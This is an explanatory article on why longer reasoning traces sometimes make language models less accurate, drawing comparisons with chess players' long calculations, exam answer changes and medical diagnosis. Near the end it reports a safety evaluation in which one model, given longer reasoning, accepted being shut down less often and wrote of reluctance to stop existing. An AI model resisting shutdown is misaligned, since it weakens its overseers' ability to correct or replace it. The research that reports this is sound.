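# When extended deliberation leads reasoning models to worse decisions

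## What reasoning models do when they deliberate

A reasoning model is a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it gives its answer. The chain of thought, or trace, is ordinary text made up of calculations, guesses, checks and second thoughts. Engineers call the computation used to write it test-time compute, as distinct from the computation used in training. More test-time compute usually leads to better answers. Sometimes, though, a model reaches a sound conclusion and then reverses it, abandons a line of analysis halfway through, or settles on an answer it has barely examined. Chess players call a similar pattern Kotov syndrome, in which a player calculates for a long time without reaching a conclusion, then suddenly makes a move they have hardly analysed. Researchers disagree about why models do this, and much of the disagreement is about how a trace comes about and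 how to measure what happens inside it.

### How a model produces a trace

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and all the text so far. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Every later step therefore depends on the trace, and the model cannot erase any of it. If the model writes "wait, that is wrong", the wrong line stays in the trace and still influences what follows. Because each token is drawn at random, the same question can also produce a correct trace on one run and an incorrect one on the next.

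These traces are long because of reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more probable. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero. The model received questions with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics, and a template that put reasoning before the answer. It wrote a group of responses to each question, and a rule-based program scored them on format and the correctness of the final answer. Training then raised the probability of the responses that scored above their group's average. Training at this stage included no worked examples and no reward for length, but the responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Checking, reflection and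 attempts at alternative methods became more common, and at one point in training the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent.

These habits probably originate before reinforcement learning. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) found self-checking in some models before any such training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a survey by Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026), reports that models which already verify, backtrack, set sub-goals and work backwards from the goal gain most from reinforcement learning. The survey also cites evidence that reflection during answering is largely confirmatory and rarely changes the final output.

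The reward depends on the final answer, so a model that reaches the right answer, leaves it and later returns to it earns as much as one that stops as soon as it gets there. This gives the model no direct reason to stop early. Guo and colleagues noted that R1 still reasoned excessively on simple questions.

### Budgets, effort settings and forced answers

Developers and users can control the length of a trace in two main ways. A thinking budget limits the number of tokens the model may use for it. An effort setting, such as low, medium or high, influences how long the model thinks without fixing the length. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the setting is a line of text in the prompt, "Reasoning Effort: 75", on a scale from 1 to 100, as the prompts in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) show. Some models can also skip the trace. DeepSeek-V4 does so by opening its response with the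 marker that normally closes the thinking block, according to the model description on Interfaze's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

Settings with the same name can mean different things. In April 2026, Anthropic offered a token cap (it has since recommended effort levels), OpenAI and Google offered tiers, and the hosting company Together AI offered an on/off switch. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared the lightest setting of each and found that the average number of reasoning tokens per call differed by a factor of roughly 100.

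Researchers test what a model would have answered partway through its reasoning by cutting the trace and making the model answer at once, a method called a forced answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, did this after every line of a trace by appending a fixed sentence, worded as the model's own, about suddenly having the answer. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, did it every 512 tokens on a side branch, while the original trace continued unchanged. The method is a little crude. When a cut-off trace also produced an answer unprompted, the two answers were both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases.

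Forcing a model to answer partway through a trace lets researchers compare two probabilities at that point. Stop-now accuracy is the probability that the forced answer is correct. Final accuracy is the probability, judged at that point, that the answer will be correct if the model keeps thinking. Stopping improves the chance of a correct answer exactly when stop-now accuracy is higher than final accuracy. Zhou and colleagues give the example of two traces that each have a 50% chance of ending correct. The answer available now has a 75% chance of being correct in the first trace and a 25% chance in the second. The model should stop in the first and continue in the second, but a forecast of the final result alone would be the same for both.

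### An invented trace

Suppose a model is asked how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 5, and the options are 10, 15, 18 and 21. The right answer is 15. The trace below and the forced answers beside it are invented.

| Line | Text of the trace | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First digit 1: the other two add up to 4. That is 1+3, 2+2, 3+1, so three ways. | 10 |
| 2 | Wait, zero is allowed. 0+4 and 4+0 count too, so five ways. | 15 |
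| 3 | First digit 2 gives four ways, then three, two, one. 5+4+3+2+1 = 15. | 15 |
| 4 | But am I handling the zeros correctly? Let me try another method. | 15 |
| 5 | Sharing 5 units among three digits can be done in 21 ways. Some of those start with zero. | 21 |
| 6 | Alternatively, list them: 104, 113, 122, 131, 140, 203... | 21 |
| 7 | The zeros must bring it a little below 21. The answer is 18. | 18 |

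In line 2, the model catches a real slip and repairs it. This kind of useful self-correction is a large part of what a trace is for. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) measured how often responses with at least one detected failure still reached the right final answer. On tasks that reward step-by-step computation, reasoning models recovered this way two to three times as often as instruct models, which answer without a long trace. But their recovery rate on one of those tasks, a set of visual puzzles, was 23.0%. On LogiQA2, a logic test that the paper classes as pattern matching, the instruct models recovered more often.

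The trace as a whole is a case of harmful overthinking, in which a model reaches a correct answer and then loses it by continuing to reason. Caldarella and colleagues define it using the forced answers. Let $z_i$ be 1 if the forced answer after line $i$ is correct and 0 otherwise, and let $N$ be the last line. Harmful overthinking has occurred if $z_i = 1$ for some earlier line and $z_N = 0$. Here the sequence is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0. If the model had taken the same detours but returned to 15, the additional lines would count as verbose overthinking, which uses extra tokens but leaves the answer intact.

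Underthinking means leaving a promising approach too early and switching to another, and the model did this at line 5. Its new method was sound. Six of the 21 combinations start with zero, so subtracting them would have left 15 and confirmed the answer the model already had. Instead, the model started a list and then abandoned that too.

At line 7, the model commits rashly to 18, which no line of the trace derives or tests. The number is only an available option a little below 21, and nothing in the trace refutes the count completed at line 3.

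These events can occur separately. A model may abandon good ideas without ever having held the right answer, and a rash commitment may happen to be correct. Researchers can detect harmful overthinking from forced answers, because it is defined only by which answers were right and when. But to detect underthinking or a rash commitment, they have to read the reasoning and judge whether an abandoned line was promising or whether the final choice had any support.

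### How much thinking buys

The cleanest comparison runs one model with and without a reasoning trace. The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports this comparison for a whole family of models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the largest, V4-Pro, as listed on NVIDIA's *deepseek v4 pro*.

| Benchmark | No trace | High effort | Max effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT February 2026 (competition mathematics) | 31.7 | 94.0 | 95.2 |
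| IMOAnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 35.3 | 88.0 | 89.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 56.8 | 89.8 | 93.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 7.7 | 34.5 | 37.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 72.9 | 89.1 | 90.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) | 82.9 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| SimpleQA-Verified (short factual questions) | 45.0 | 46.2 | 57.9 |

In mathematics, the trace lets a model that otherwise fails most problems solve nearly all of them. These figures may somewhat overstate the trace's benefit, since a model that has learned to reason in a trace may be unusually weak without one. V4-Pro without a trace scores lower on HMMT than the smaller V4-Flash, which scores 40.8.

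Other 2026 measurements also show higher scores with thinking, but the size of the gain varies. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), a benchmark from Meta, measures ability in logits (the logarithm of the odds), and its entire leaderboard spans about three logits. Google's Gemma 4 31B scores -0.85 with thinking off and +0.17 with medium thinking. The gap is narrower for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the Intelligence Index, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis compiles from ten evaluations, it scores 45 without a reasoning trace (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)*) and 53 at max effort (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Several of those evaluations are agentic, meaning the model uses tools over many steps, and it may do some of its thinking in its visible output even without a trace.

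Returns diminish as effort rises. On a newer version of the index, whose scores are not comparable with those just given, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists 43 at low effort, 52 at medium, 55 at both high and extra-high, and 57 at max. Output tokens rise from 10.3 million at low effort to 54.3 million at max. Patel and colleagues found gains of 0.6 to 0.9 logits between low and high effort for six models, but only 0.012 for GPT 5.4 Pro between high and extra-high. Extra effort helps most on hard problems. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), high effort raised the accuracy of OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS-20B from 82.5% to 86.3% over all 160 items, but from 53.8% to 69.2% on the third that people found hardest.

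Reasoning traces improve performance in mathematics and programming, but there are exceptional tasks on which they do not help. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested operations on single characters, which current models perform almost perfectly anyway. Thinking made no real difference to Gemma 4 31B on these tasks, and it made Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes. In sentiment analysis, *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found that thinking helped in 12 of 14 comparisons on identifying fine-grained emotions, but had mixed results on the simpler task of rating Amazon reviews. Researchers have also built tasks on which accuracy falls steadily as thinking gets longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling.

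### Two questions about length

Longer traces are more often wrong, and the pattern is easy to reproduce. *Know When to Stop* (2026) took 960 traces from a small Nemotron model on AIME 2024, sorted them by length, and found that accuracy fell with each step up in length. The paper takes this as confirmation that the extra computation is largely unproductive.

The correlation between trace length and error cannot show whether making a trace longer makes it wrong, because problems differ in difficulty. Patel and colleagues found that essentially every model produces longer traces for harder prompts. Since models also make more mistakes on harder problems, long traces would be wrong more often even if thinking longer never turned a right answer into a wrong one.

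Curves that plot accuracy against budget can mislead in the same way when they average only over the traces still running. If three of four running traces hold the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the remaining pair is 50%, down from 75%, even though no answer has changed. Zhou and colleagues separate out this survivorship effect by following the same traces from one budget to the next. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of R1 on 367 mathematics problems, accuracy among unfinished traces fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept running improved by 8.5 points, but the exit of traces that were already correct lowered the average by 16.8 points.

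Direct testing of the causal question suggests a smaller effect. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points at which this model held a correct answer and let it continue four times from each. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average, and the model never lost the answer at 348 of the 379 points. Caldarella and colleagues, who mostly studied models that reason about images, report far more harm, 11% on multiple-choice questions and 24% on free-form ones. Part of the difference may come from how they count. They force an answer before the first line and after every line, and each extra test gives a lucky guess another chance to be counted as a correct answer that the model later lost.

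The loss is real, though its size is disputed, and there are three explanations for the failures. The first is that long deliberation itself causes errors, because each further step is another chance to abandon a right answer. The second is that hard problems cause both the long traces and the errors, so length is mostly a sign of difficulty. The third is that the model searches badly. It leaves good lines of reasoning too early and fails to use results it has already obtained, as in the invented trace, where it answers 18 after finishing a count a few lines earlier and getting 15.

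## How human experts go wrong when they calculate for long

Chess is the closest human comparison. Players think for minutes at a time, tournaments record how long each move takes, and chess engines, which play far better than any human, can score the moves. Chess players had also described making worse decisions after long calculation well before anyone built a reasoning model.

### Kotov's account

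Alexander Kotov, a Soviet grandmaster, wrote a book about how players choose their moves. It came out in Russian in 1970 and in English a year later as *Think Like a Grandmaster*, according to the Chess.com article *How To Find The Best Chess Move*. In it, Kotov admits that he was once seriously bad at analysis and became a grandmaster only after he had improved, according to a review on the same site, *"Think Like a Grandmaster" by Alexander Kotov*. His first chapter opens with examples of players who think in circles, repeatedly go over the same variations (sequences of moves and replies), or judge a position without calculating anything.

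One of these failures is now named after him. The steps below follow the description in another Chess.com article, *Kotov Syndrome*, but the moves and times are invented.

1. The position is complicated, and several moves deserve a look. The player starts with a knight sacrifice, calculates for ten minutes and finds no clear advantage at the end of it.
2. The player turns to a quiet rook move, calculates that for eight minutes and does not like the result either.
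3. Perhaps the sacrifice was better after all. The player goes back to it, works through the same variations and reaches the same conclusion, then does the same with the rook move, and so on.
4. By now the clock is running low, or the player is tired.
5. The player gives up on both moves and pushes a pawn instead, without having calculated that move at all. A move chosen this way can be a blunder that costs the game.

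This player never reaches a conclusion worth keeping, so the sequence is not a case of harmful overthinking. But the player may well have considered the right move. In a bad position even the best move has unpleasant consequences, so a player who insists on a pleasant variation will reject it every time. The pawn push may look attractive mainly because the player has not yet spent ten minutes finding its flaws.

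### The remedies and their critics

Kotov's remedy was a fixed order of work. The player first lists the candidate moves, the ones that look promising, then analyses each in turn, going through every branch only once. Finally, the player compares the positions at the ends of the branches and picks the best. Kotov called this structure the tree of analysis. In the sequence above, the player would have analysed the pawn push before the clock ran down if it had been on the list, and the once-only rule would have ruled out going back to the sacrifice.

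Later players kept the idea of candidate moves but relaxed the rules. Rafael Leitao's *The Candidate Moves Technique* says that no grandmaster calculates as strictly as Kotov asked, and recommends a method from the grandmaster John Nunn instead. Nunn was also among the critics of the once-only rule, according to *Candidate Moves*, an article on the chess website Lichess.

The trainer Zlotnik, who edited the second Russian edition of Kotov's book, objects to both rules in his own book, according to a review on Lichess. In a complex position, a player may be unable to list all the candidates without calculating some of them first. A variation that narrowly fails can also suggest another way of carrying out the same idea. If the knight sacrifice fails only because a pawn guards one square, for example, the player can look for a way to remove the pawn and then recheck the sacrifice. The players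 Kotov describes go back without any new idea, but his rule against returning to a variation also forbids useful returns like this one.

Kotov also told players to write a move down before making it, to break out of a one-sided view of it, and he thought groups often analyse worse than individuals. The cognitive scientist who writes Lichess' *Science of Chess* thought several of these tips would be easy to test, but did not know whether anyone had done so.

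Kotov syndrome is a coach's observation, and nobody seems to have measured how often it happens or whether Kotov's rules make it rarer. Ordinary game records can't settle either question because they show how long a player thought and which move they played, but not which moves they considered. At the 2026 Candidates Tournament, which selects a challenger for the world title, Hikaru Nakamura spent almost 68 minutes on a single move against Javokhir Sindarov and made a mistake. This fits Kotov's pattern, but Nakamura may also have examined the move carefully and misjudged it. NDpatzer, in *Science of Chess*, adds that spending the time might still have been the right decision. To identify Kotov syndrome, researchers would need players to think aloud during a real game with the clock running.

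### Long thinks and worse moves

In professional chess, long thinks tend to end in worse moves. Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter (2026), in *Speed and quality of complex strategic decisions*, analysed more than 215,000 moves from around 3,600 in-person games between professionals with Elo ratings of at least 2,500, roughly grandmaster strength. The games were classical, with at least two hours per player; rapid, typically with 15 minutes plus ten seconds per move; or blitz, typically with three minutes plus two seconds per move. They left out each player's first 15 moves, since professionals often play these from memory. They analysed every later position with the engine Stockfish 17 to a search depth of 22 moves, and counted a decision as good if the player chose the engine's best move.

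The study compares moves by the same player in the same game, so differences in skill, opponent or form on the day cannot explain the result. It also controls for the time left on the player's clock, the complexity of the position, and the evaluation gap, which is the difference in value between the best move and the second best. It measures complexity by the number of positions the engine had to examine to reach its fixed depth. When the evaluation gap is small, the best move is hard to tell apart from the next one.

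The table shows how the chance of playing the best move changed with each extra minute of thought, in percentage points.

| Format | Moves | Before these three controls | After them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 80,633 | -2.3 | -1.8 |
| Rapid | 62,825 | -13.4 | -10.8 |
| Blitz | 73,945 | -66.6 | -55.0 |

The blitz figures look dramatic because a minute is a third of a player's typical starting time. When the researchers instead divided each format's moves into ten equal groups by time taken, the chance of playing the best move fell steadily from the fastest group to the slowest, at a similar rate in all three formats. The pattern therefore cannot be explained by a few instant, obvious moves.

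The association between long thinking and worse results also held in middlegames and endgames, in good positions and bad ones, and when the researchers excluded positions in which the opponent had just captured something or given check. They found no evidence that it varied with the player's strength. Long thinking went with the worst results in complex positions and when time was short. The association was weaker when the player had plenty of time and the best move stood out.

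In an earlier preprint, *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022), the same researchers used 80,359 moves from classical games to study what makes players think for longer. Players spent more time on complex positions and on positions with a small evaluation gap. They also spent more time when they had more left on the clock, and each extra minute was associated with about six more seconds spent on the move.

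This last habit makes it harder to tell whether having more time helps. When the researchers did not control for thinking time, each extra minute left on the clock was associated with a 0.19-percentage-point lower chance of playing the best move. When they controlled for time spent on the move, complexity and the evaluation gap, each extra minute was associated with a 0.06-point higher chance, or between three and four points per hour. The researchers suggest that players with more time left may feel less stress.

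Another possible explanation is that the positions differ in difficulty. Suppose two players each spend five minutes on a move, one with ninety minutes left and the other with ten. The second player is using half of their remaining time, and would probably do that only in a very difficult position. If the engine's measures miss part of that difficulty, the player who is short of time will tend to do worse even if the clock has no effect.

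Hidden difficulty is also the researchers' preferred explanation for their main result. An engine can measure how much searching a position requires, but not how hard it is for a particular person. Players move quickly when they recognise the right move; otherwise they think for a long time and may still miss it. The researchers connect this with drift-diffusion models, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until they have enough to decide. In an LMU press release, *Complex decisions* (2026), Sunde put the finding more strongly, saying that with measurable difficulty held constant "somebody who thinks for longer will make worse decisions". That is true of the averages, but nobody assigned the players their thinking times, so the study cannot show that a player would have done better by moving sooner. It also has no equivalent of a forced answer, because nobody knows which move a player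 preferred after one minute or after five.

### What happens when experts have less time

Comparing the same players under different time limits comes closer to an experiment. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, studied 20 grandmasters who played both a standard and a blitz tournament in the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee in 1998 or 1999. The analysis used 104 matched pairs of games, so that each player faced the same opponents in both formats. Players had about three minutes per move in the standard games and 7.5 seconds in the blitz.

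The players played much worse in the blitz games than in the standard games, the opposite of what we would expect if long thinking did more harm than good. An engine marked 20% of moves in the standard games and 27% in the blitz games as blunders, defined here as any move worse than the engine's own choice. The average blunder grew from 0.98 to 1.45 pawns, where one pawn is a considerable advantage at this level. The average loss per move, which combines the frequency and size of blunders, nearly doubled from 0.20 to 0.38 pawns and was higher in blitz for 18 of the 20 players.

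Vidulich and Tsang also review earlier studies with similar results. Chabris and Hearst (2003) found that grandmasters made more and larger blunders in rapid games than in standard games. Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players five minutes for each tactical position and asked them to think aloud. This let the researchers compare the first move a player mentioned with the player's final choice, which is about as close as chess research comes to a forced answer.

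The final moves were better on average than the first ones, both for the stronger players (average rating 2,194) and for the weaker ones (1,836), and the improvement was especially clear in difficult positions. In those positions, the stronger players kept their first idea only 22% of the time, compared with 73% in easy positions. The comparison is rough, because the first move a person mentions is not necessarily the one they would have played at that moment.

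Some psychologists think that experts need very little time because they mainly recognise patterns. Burns (2004) found that chess players' rankings in five-minute games accounted for 64% to 81% of the variation in their rankings from slower games. Gobet and Simon pointed to the world champion Garry Kasparov, who played only slightly worse when he faced several masters at the same time. Critics reply that his performance fell from a rating of 2,750 to 2,646, enough to move him from first in the world to about 60th. Burns's result is also compatible with players doing much worse in fast games, because rankings only compare players with each other and can stay much the same when everybody plays worse.

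In the second study by Vidulich and Tsang, both patterns appear in the same games. They took move times from 11 world championship matches between seven champions, from Mikhail Botvinnik to Kasparov. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and then received another hour. The champions spent more than six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20, but less than two by moves 36 to 40. From move 21, they blundered more as they sped up. After move 40, when they had the extra hour, they slowed down and blundered much less.

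Yet moves that took less than a minute were better on average than slower moves in every scored stretch of the game except moves 36 to 40, just before the deadline. Champions usually had a good reason when they chose to move fast, but they made many more mistakes when they were forced to move fast. The slower moves included more blunders than the fast moves, but the blunders were smaller. Vidulich and Tsang suggest that the extra thought may have been needed to prevent bigger mistakes.

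*A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2023) shows the same contrast in millions of online chess moves from Lichess, where players choose between games lasting from seconds to many minutes. Howard used the differences between these time limits to isolate the effect of thinking time and found that more time leads to better moves. A direct comparison of fast and slow moves is biased because players take longer over harder moves.

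### Whether players spend their time where it pays

More thinking can help on average and still be wasted in particular positions. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, measured how much there was to gain from thinking in each position of about 12.5 million Lichess games. They used Stockfish to find the best move after a minimal search, $m_{\text{shallow}}$, and after a deep search, $m_{\text{deep}}$. They then valued both moves by the deep search, as a probability of winning $U$. The benefit of thinking is the difference:

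$$\Delta U = U(m_{\text{deep}}) - U(m_{\text{shallow}})$$

It is zero when the move that looks best at a glance really is the best.

In all 11 time formats, players thought longer when the benefit was larger. In ten-minute games, they thought about 6.7 seconds longer when the benefit was 0.4 than when it was 0. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, but even their correlations were weak, mostly about 0.1 to 0.2.

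Players also thought longer in some positions where doing so had no benefit. In these positions, a deeper search greatly changed the values of several moves but left the same move ranked first. The players could not have known in advance that their first choice would still be best, so thinking longer was a reasonable precaution.

Howard applied a stricter test, asking whether the last bit of time spent on a move helps as much as not having that time hurts later in the game. For skilled players, the benefit and the harm were too close to tell apart. Unskilled players spent too long on their moves, especially when they had little time left.

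This kind of overthinking still tended to improve the move, but it used up time that would have helped more later. Lichess beeps and changes the colour of the clock when a player's time gets low. After this warning, players moved faster and made larger mistakes, and unskilled players reacted most strongly. This suggests that long thinking had not been spoiling their moves, though the beep itself could have caused the larger mistakes by unsettling them.

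Carow and Witzig (2024), in *Time Pressure and Strategic Risk-Taking in Professional Chess*, found that professionals chose more cautious moves under time pressure. They studied the chess World Cups from 2013 to 2023, where thinking time varied for reasons that were plausibly outside the players' control. The finding does not rule out Kotov's ending, since a player can choose a cautious move without examining it, but it does suggest that players who are short of time do not typically make desperate gambles.

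### First ideas and second thoughts

Even with plenty of time, a player can also go wrong by failing to get away from the first idea. Psychologists call this fixation, or the Einstellung effect. In 2008 Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed expert chess players positions with both a well-known checkmating pattern and a shorter, less familiar checkmate. Players who saw the familiar pattern tended to miss the shorter solution, although comparable players could find it when the familiar pattern did not work. The players reported that they were looking for something better, but eye tracking showed that their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

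These players kept returning to one move, whereas Kotov's player cannot choose between two. Fixation may also explain why good players sometimes overlook an obvious reply. The Lichess column on Kotov's book suggests confirmation bias as an explanation, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A player who likes a move will explore how it might succeed and neglect the reply that refutes it. More time does not help much if the player spends it on the same favourable variations.

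In medicine, too, slow answers are more often wrong. Jonathan Sherbino and colleagues (2012) had resident doctors, who are still in specialist training, diagnose written cases on a computer, and found that correct diagnoses came faster than incorrect ones. Geoffrey Norman and colleagues (2014) then tested whether speed itself mattered by telling one group of residents to work quickly and another to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer, but both groups diagnosed about 45% of the cases correctly, perhaps because another twenty seconds of thought does not help a doctor who does not know the disease.

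Eraser marks on exams show how often people lose a right answer by reconsidering it. Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller (2005) examined these marks on more than 1,500 students' multiple-choice papers. Of the changed answers, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% went from right to wrong, and the rest went from one wrong answer to another. Students still tend to believe they should stick with their first instinct. One reason, according to the same research, is that people regret changing a right answer more than leaving a wrong one.

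Students who change their answers on second thought lose some right ones, but they gain about twice as many. This ratio depends on students being free to choose which answers to reconsider. They mostly change the ones they doubt, which are more likely to be wrong. If an examiner made them reconsider every answer, including the ones they were sure of, the ratio could be much worse.

### Five human causes

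At least five different things can turn a long deliberation into a bad decision.

- The clock connects one decision to the next. Time spent on one move is no longer available for later ones, so a long think can improve the current move and cause a blunder ten moves afterwards. In Kotov's sequence the shortage arrives during the same move.

- Fatigue builds up over a game. Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, compared professionals with a chess engine that they had restricted to roughly human strength. As games went on, the players became less likely to find moves that improved on the engine's choice. This measures tiredness over a whole game, and the effect of a single long think may be different.

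- Memory is limited, and a player has to hold every imagined position in mind. Kotov passed on a warning from the master Benjamin Blumenfeld that "the picture in your mind must be feebler" than the view of the real board. He therefore advised players to look again after the opponent's reply, even when they had expected it. The amateur player who blogs as Blunderprone (2020) noticed the problem when branching into several variations and then trying to come back to the position on the board. The evidence here is mostly players' own experience.

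- Fixation keeps attention on the first promising idea. The player has time and energy left but uses them to re-examine a move that already looks good.

- Players may analyse the wrong things. They can go over two moves repeatedly while a third gets no attention, or stop as soon as they find a move that seems good enough. Salant and Spenkuch (2022), in *Complexity and Choice*, built a model of players who settle for a good enough move and sometimes misjudge what they examine, and tested it on hundreds of millions of moves. As the model predicted, players chose the best move less often when it was complex. Bad moves showed the reverse pattern, and players chose the complex ones more often than the simple ones. Greater skill and more time both reduced the harm.

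## The case that long deliberation itself causes the errors

The chess players chose how long to think, so longer deliberation could always be a sign of a hard position. With a language model, researchers can request a particular length of reasoning, run the same question many times and check the answer after every line. This makes it much easier to test the first of the three explanations, that long deliberation itself causes errors.

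The strongest version of this view is that thinking usually helps, but becomes a risk once the model has found the right answer. Before then, the model can gain a lot from another thousand tokens. Afterward, more thinking cannot improve the answer, and each extra step might lead the model to abandon it. The model has no certain way to detect that it has found the right answer, so on easy questions it may produce most of its trace after finding it. If this view is right, accuracy should fall when researchers raise the token budget on questions the model can already answer, and traces should contain right answers that the model later abandoned.

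### Tasks on which more thinking lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to look for cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy. They tested nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and varied the length of their reasoning traces in two ways.

In the controlled set-up, the researchers specified how much the models should reason. They prompted the Claude and open-weight models with a phrase such as "think harder" or "ultrathink" and a number of tokens, and ran OpenAI's models at low, medium and high effort. The models followed these requests only loosely, but larger budgets produced longer traces. In the natural set-up, the prompt did not mention length. The researchers sampled five answers to each question, ranked them from the shortest trace to the longest, and compared accuracy across the ranks.

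The controlled set-up is the better test of cause and effect because the researchers chose the budgets. In the natural set-up, every rank covers the same questions, but a problem during a run may both lengthen the run and make its answer wrong.

The simplest task is counting. In an example from Gema and colleagues, you have an apple and an orange, and a friend tells you in a riddle that there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. You are asked how many fruits you have. The answer is two, as it is for all 5,000 questions of this type. Each question contains one to five distractors, which are irrelevant statistics or puzzles in half of the questions and irrelevant Python code in the other half.

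When questions included irrelevant mathematics, Claude Opus 4 answered almost all of them correctly with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% with long traces. With irrelevant code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. In the natural set-up, the accuracy of DeepSeek's R1 on questions with five mathematical distractors fell from 70% on its shortest traces to 30% on its longest. Its accuracy did not fall this way in the controlled set-up.

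The traces suggest that the error happens when the model starts working on the distractor, considers the simple answer, then goes back to the distractor. It seems to be trying to use everything in the prompt, which a short trace leaves less room to do. Gema and colleagues point out that this can be a good habit, since real questions usually contain information for a reason.

OpenAI's o3 was steadier on the questions with irrelevant mathematics, perhaps partly because it wrote shorter traces. It had more trouble with trivial questions that looked like famous puzzles. One describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, as in the birthday paradox, and then asks how many rooms there are. Adding distractors made o3 more accurate on these questions, apparently because they hid the resemblance. In the natural set-up, its accuracy on them stayed about the same however long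 it thought. The mistake therefore seems to come from how o3 read the question.

In a typical item from the regression task, the model predicts a student's grade on a scale from 0 to 10 using a list of habits, such as hours of study, hours of sleep and stress level. In the real data, study hours correlate with grades at 0.73, and several other features hardly matter. Without a reasoning trace, Claude Opus 4 relied mostly on study hours. As its reasoning budget grew, its predictions correlated more strongly with sleep and stress and became less accurate.

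Here the model begins with a sensible expectation and then drifts towards spurious patterns. Longer reasoning can produce plausible reasons why sleep or stress should affect grades, but it adds no data about whether they do. The drift largely disappeared when the prompt included the habits and grades of 8 or 16 other students. Without these examples, the effect varied by model and set-up. In the controlled set-up, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse with more reasoning, but Alibaba's Qwen3-32B improved. In the natural set-up, most models showed no clear trend.

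The researchers tested deduction with 200 zebra puzzles, which give clues about several people and ask, for example, which position the designer is in. The largest puzzles have an eight-by-eight grid and need about 6,400 tokens if the model makes no wrong turns, well within the limit of 16,000. In the natural set-up, longer traces were less accurate across the models. In the shortest traces, the models worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they tried one hypothesis after another and questioned deductions they had already made. When the researchers set the budget, the pattern was much less consistent. As the budget grew, Claude Opus 4 first improved, then got worse, then recovered. The zebra puzzles are therefore weaker evidence than the counting questions that length causes errors.

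On standard arithmetic benchmarks, including one with irrelevant sentences in the questions, the models stayed highly accurate as their reasoning traces grew longer. Gema and colleagues had to build special tasks to make accuracy fall with longer reasoning, and they acknowledge that most of these tasks are artificial.

They also gave the models 15 sets of safety questions from earlier research, including one about survival. In a typical survival question, developers have built a better assistant and decided to unplug the model, which has to say whether it is okay with that. As reasoning increased, the share of answers in which Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47%. For o3 the share rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, and for R1 it stayed at about 71% to 72%.

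Without a reasoning trace, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any sense of self-preservation. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it often wrote about a reluctance to stop existing, though it also questioned whether this preference was real or simulated. A safety test with short traces can therefore miss answers that the same model gives after thinking longer. The shift in answers is not a loss of accuracy, because these questions have no correct answer.

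### Right answers that models give up

The next prediction is that models will abandon answers they already have. One sign of this is that longer attempts at a question do worse than shorter attempts at the same question. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that, compared with choosing an attempt at random, choosing the shortest of several raised average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by 2.2% to 15.7%, and choosing the longest lowered it by 5.4% to 18.8%. Differences between questions can't explain this result, but a bad start may have made some attempts both longer and less accurate.

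Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, controlled the length of reasoning directly. They added the word "Wait" whenever a model was about to stop before reaching its budget, and cut the trace off when it reached the budget. They tested two 32-billion-parameter models, s1 and a version of R1, on 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

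| Budget in tokens | R1-32B | s1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2 | 24.8 |
| 2,000 | 37.8 | 33.2 |
| 4,000 | 46.5 | 41.8 |
| 8,000 | 53.8 | 47.1 |
| 12,000 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| 16,000 | 54.9 | 45.8 |

Returns clearly diminish as the models use more tokens. R1-32B gained 8.7 points between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, but only 2 points between 8,000 and 12,000. The decline at the end is much less certain. Each of the 60 problems is worth 1.7 points, so R1-32B's loss equals less than one problem and s1-32B's about one. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, R1-32B peaked at 55.6% with 10,000 tokens and fell to 53.1% with 16,000, a difference of about five questions.

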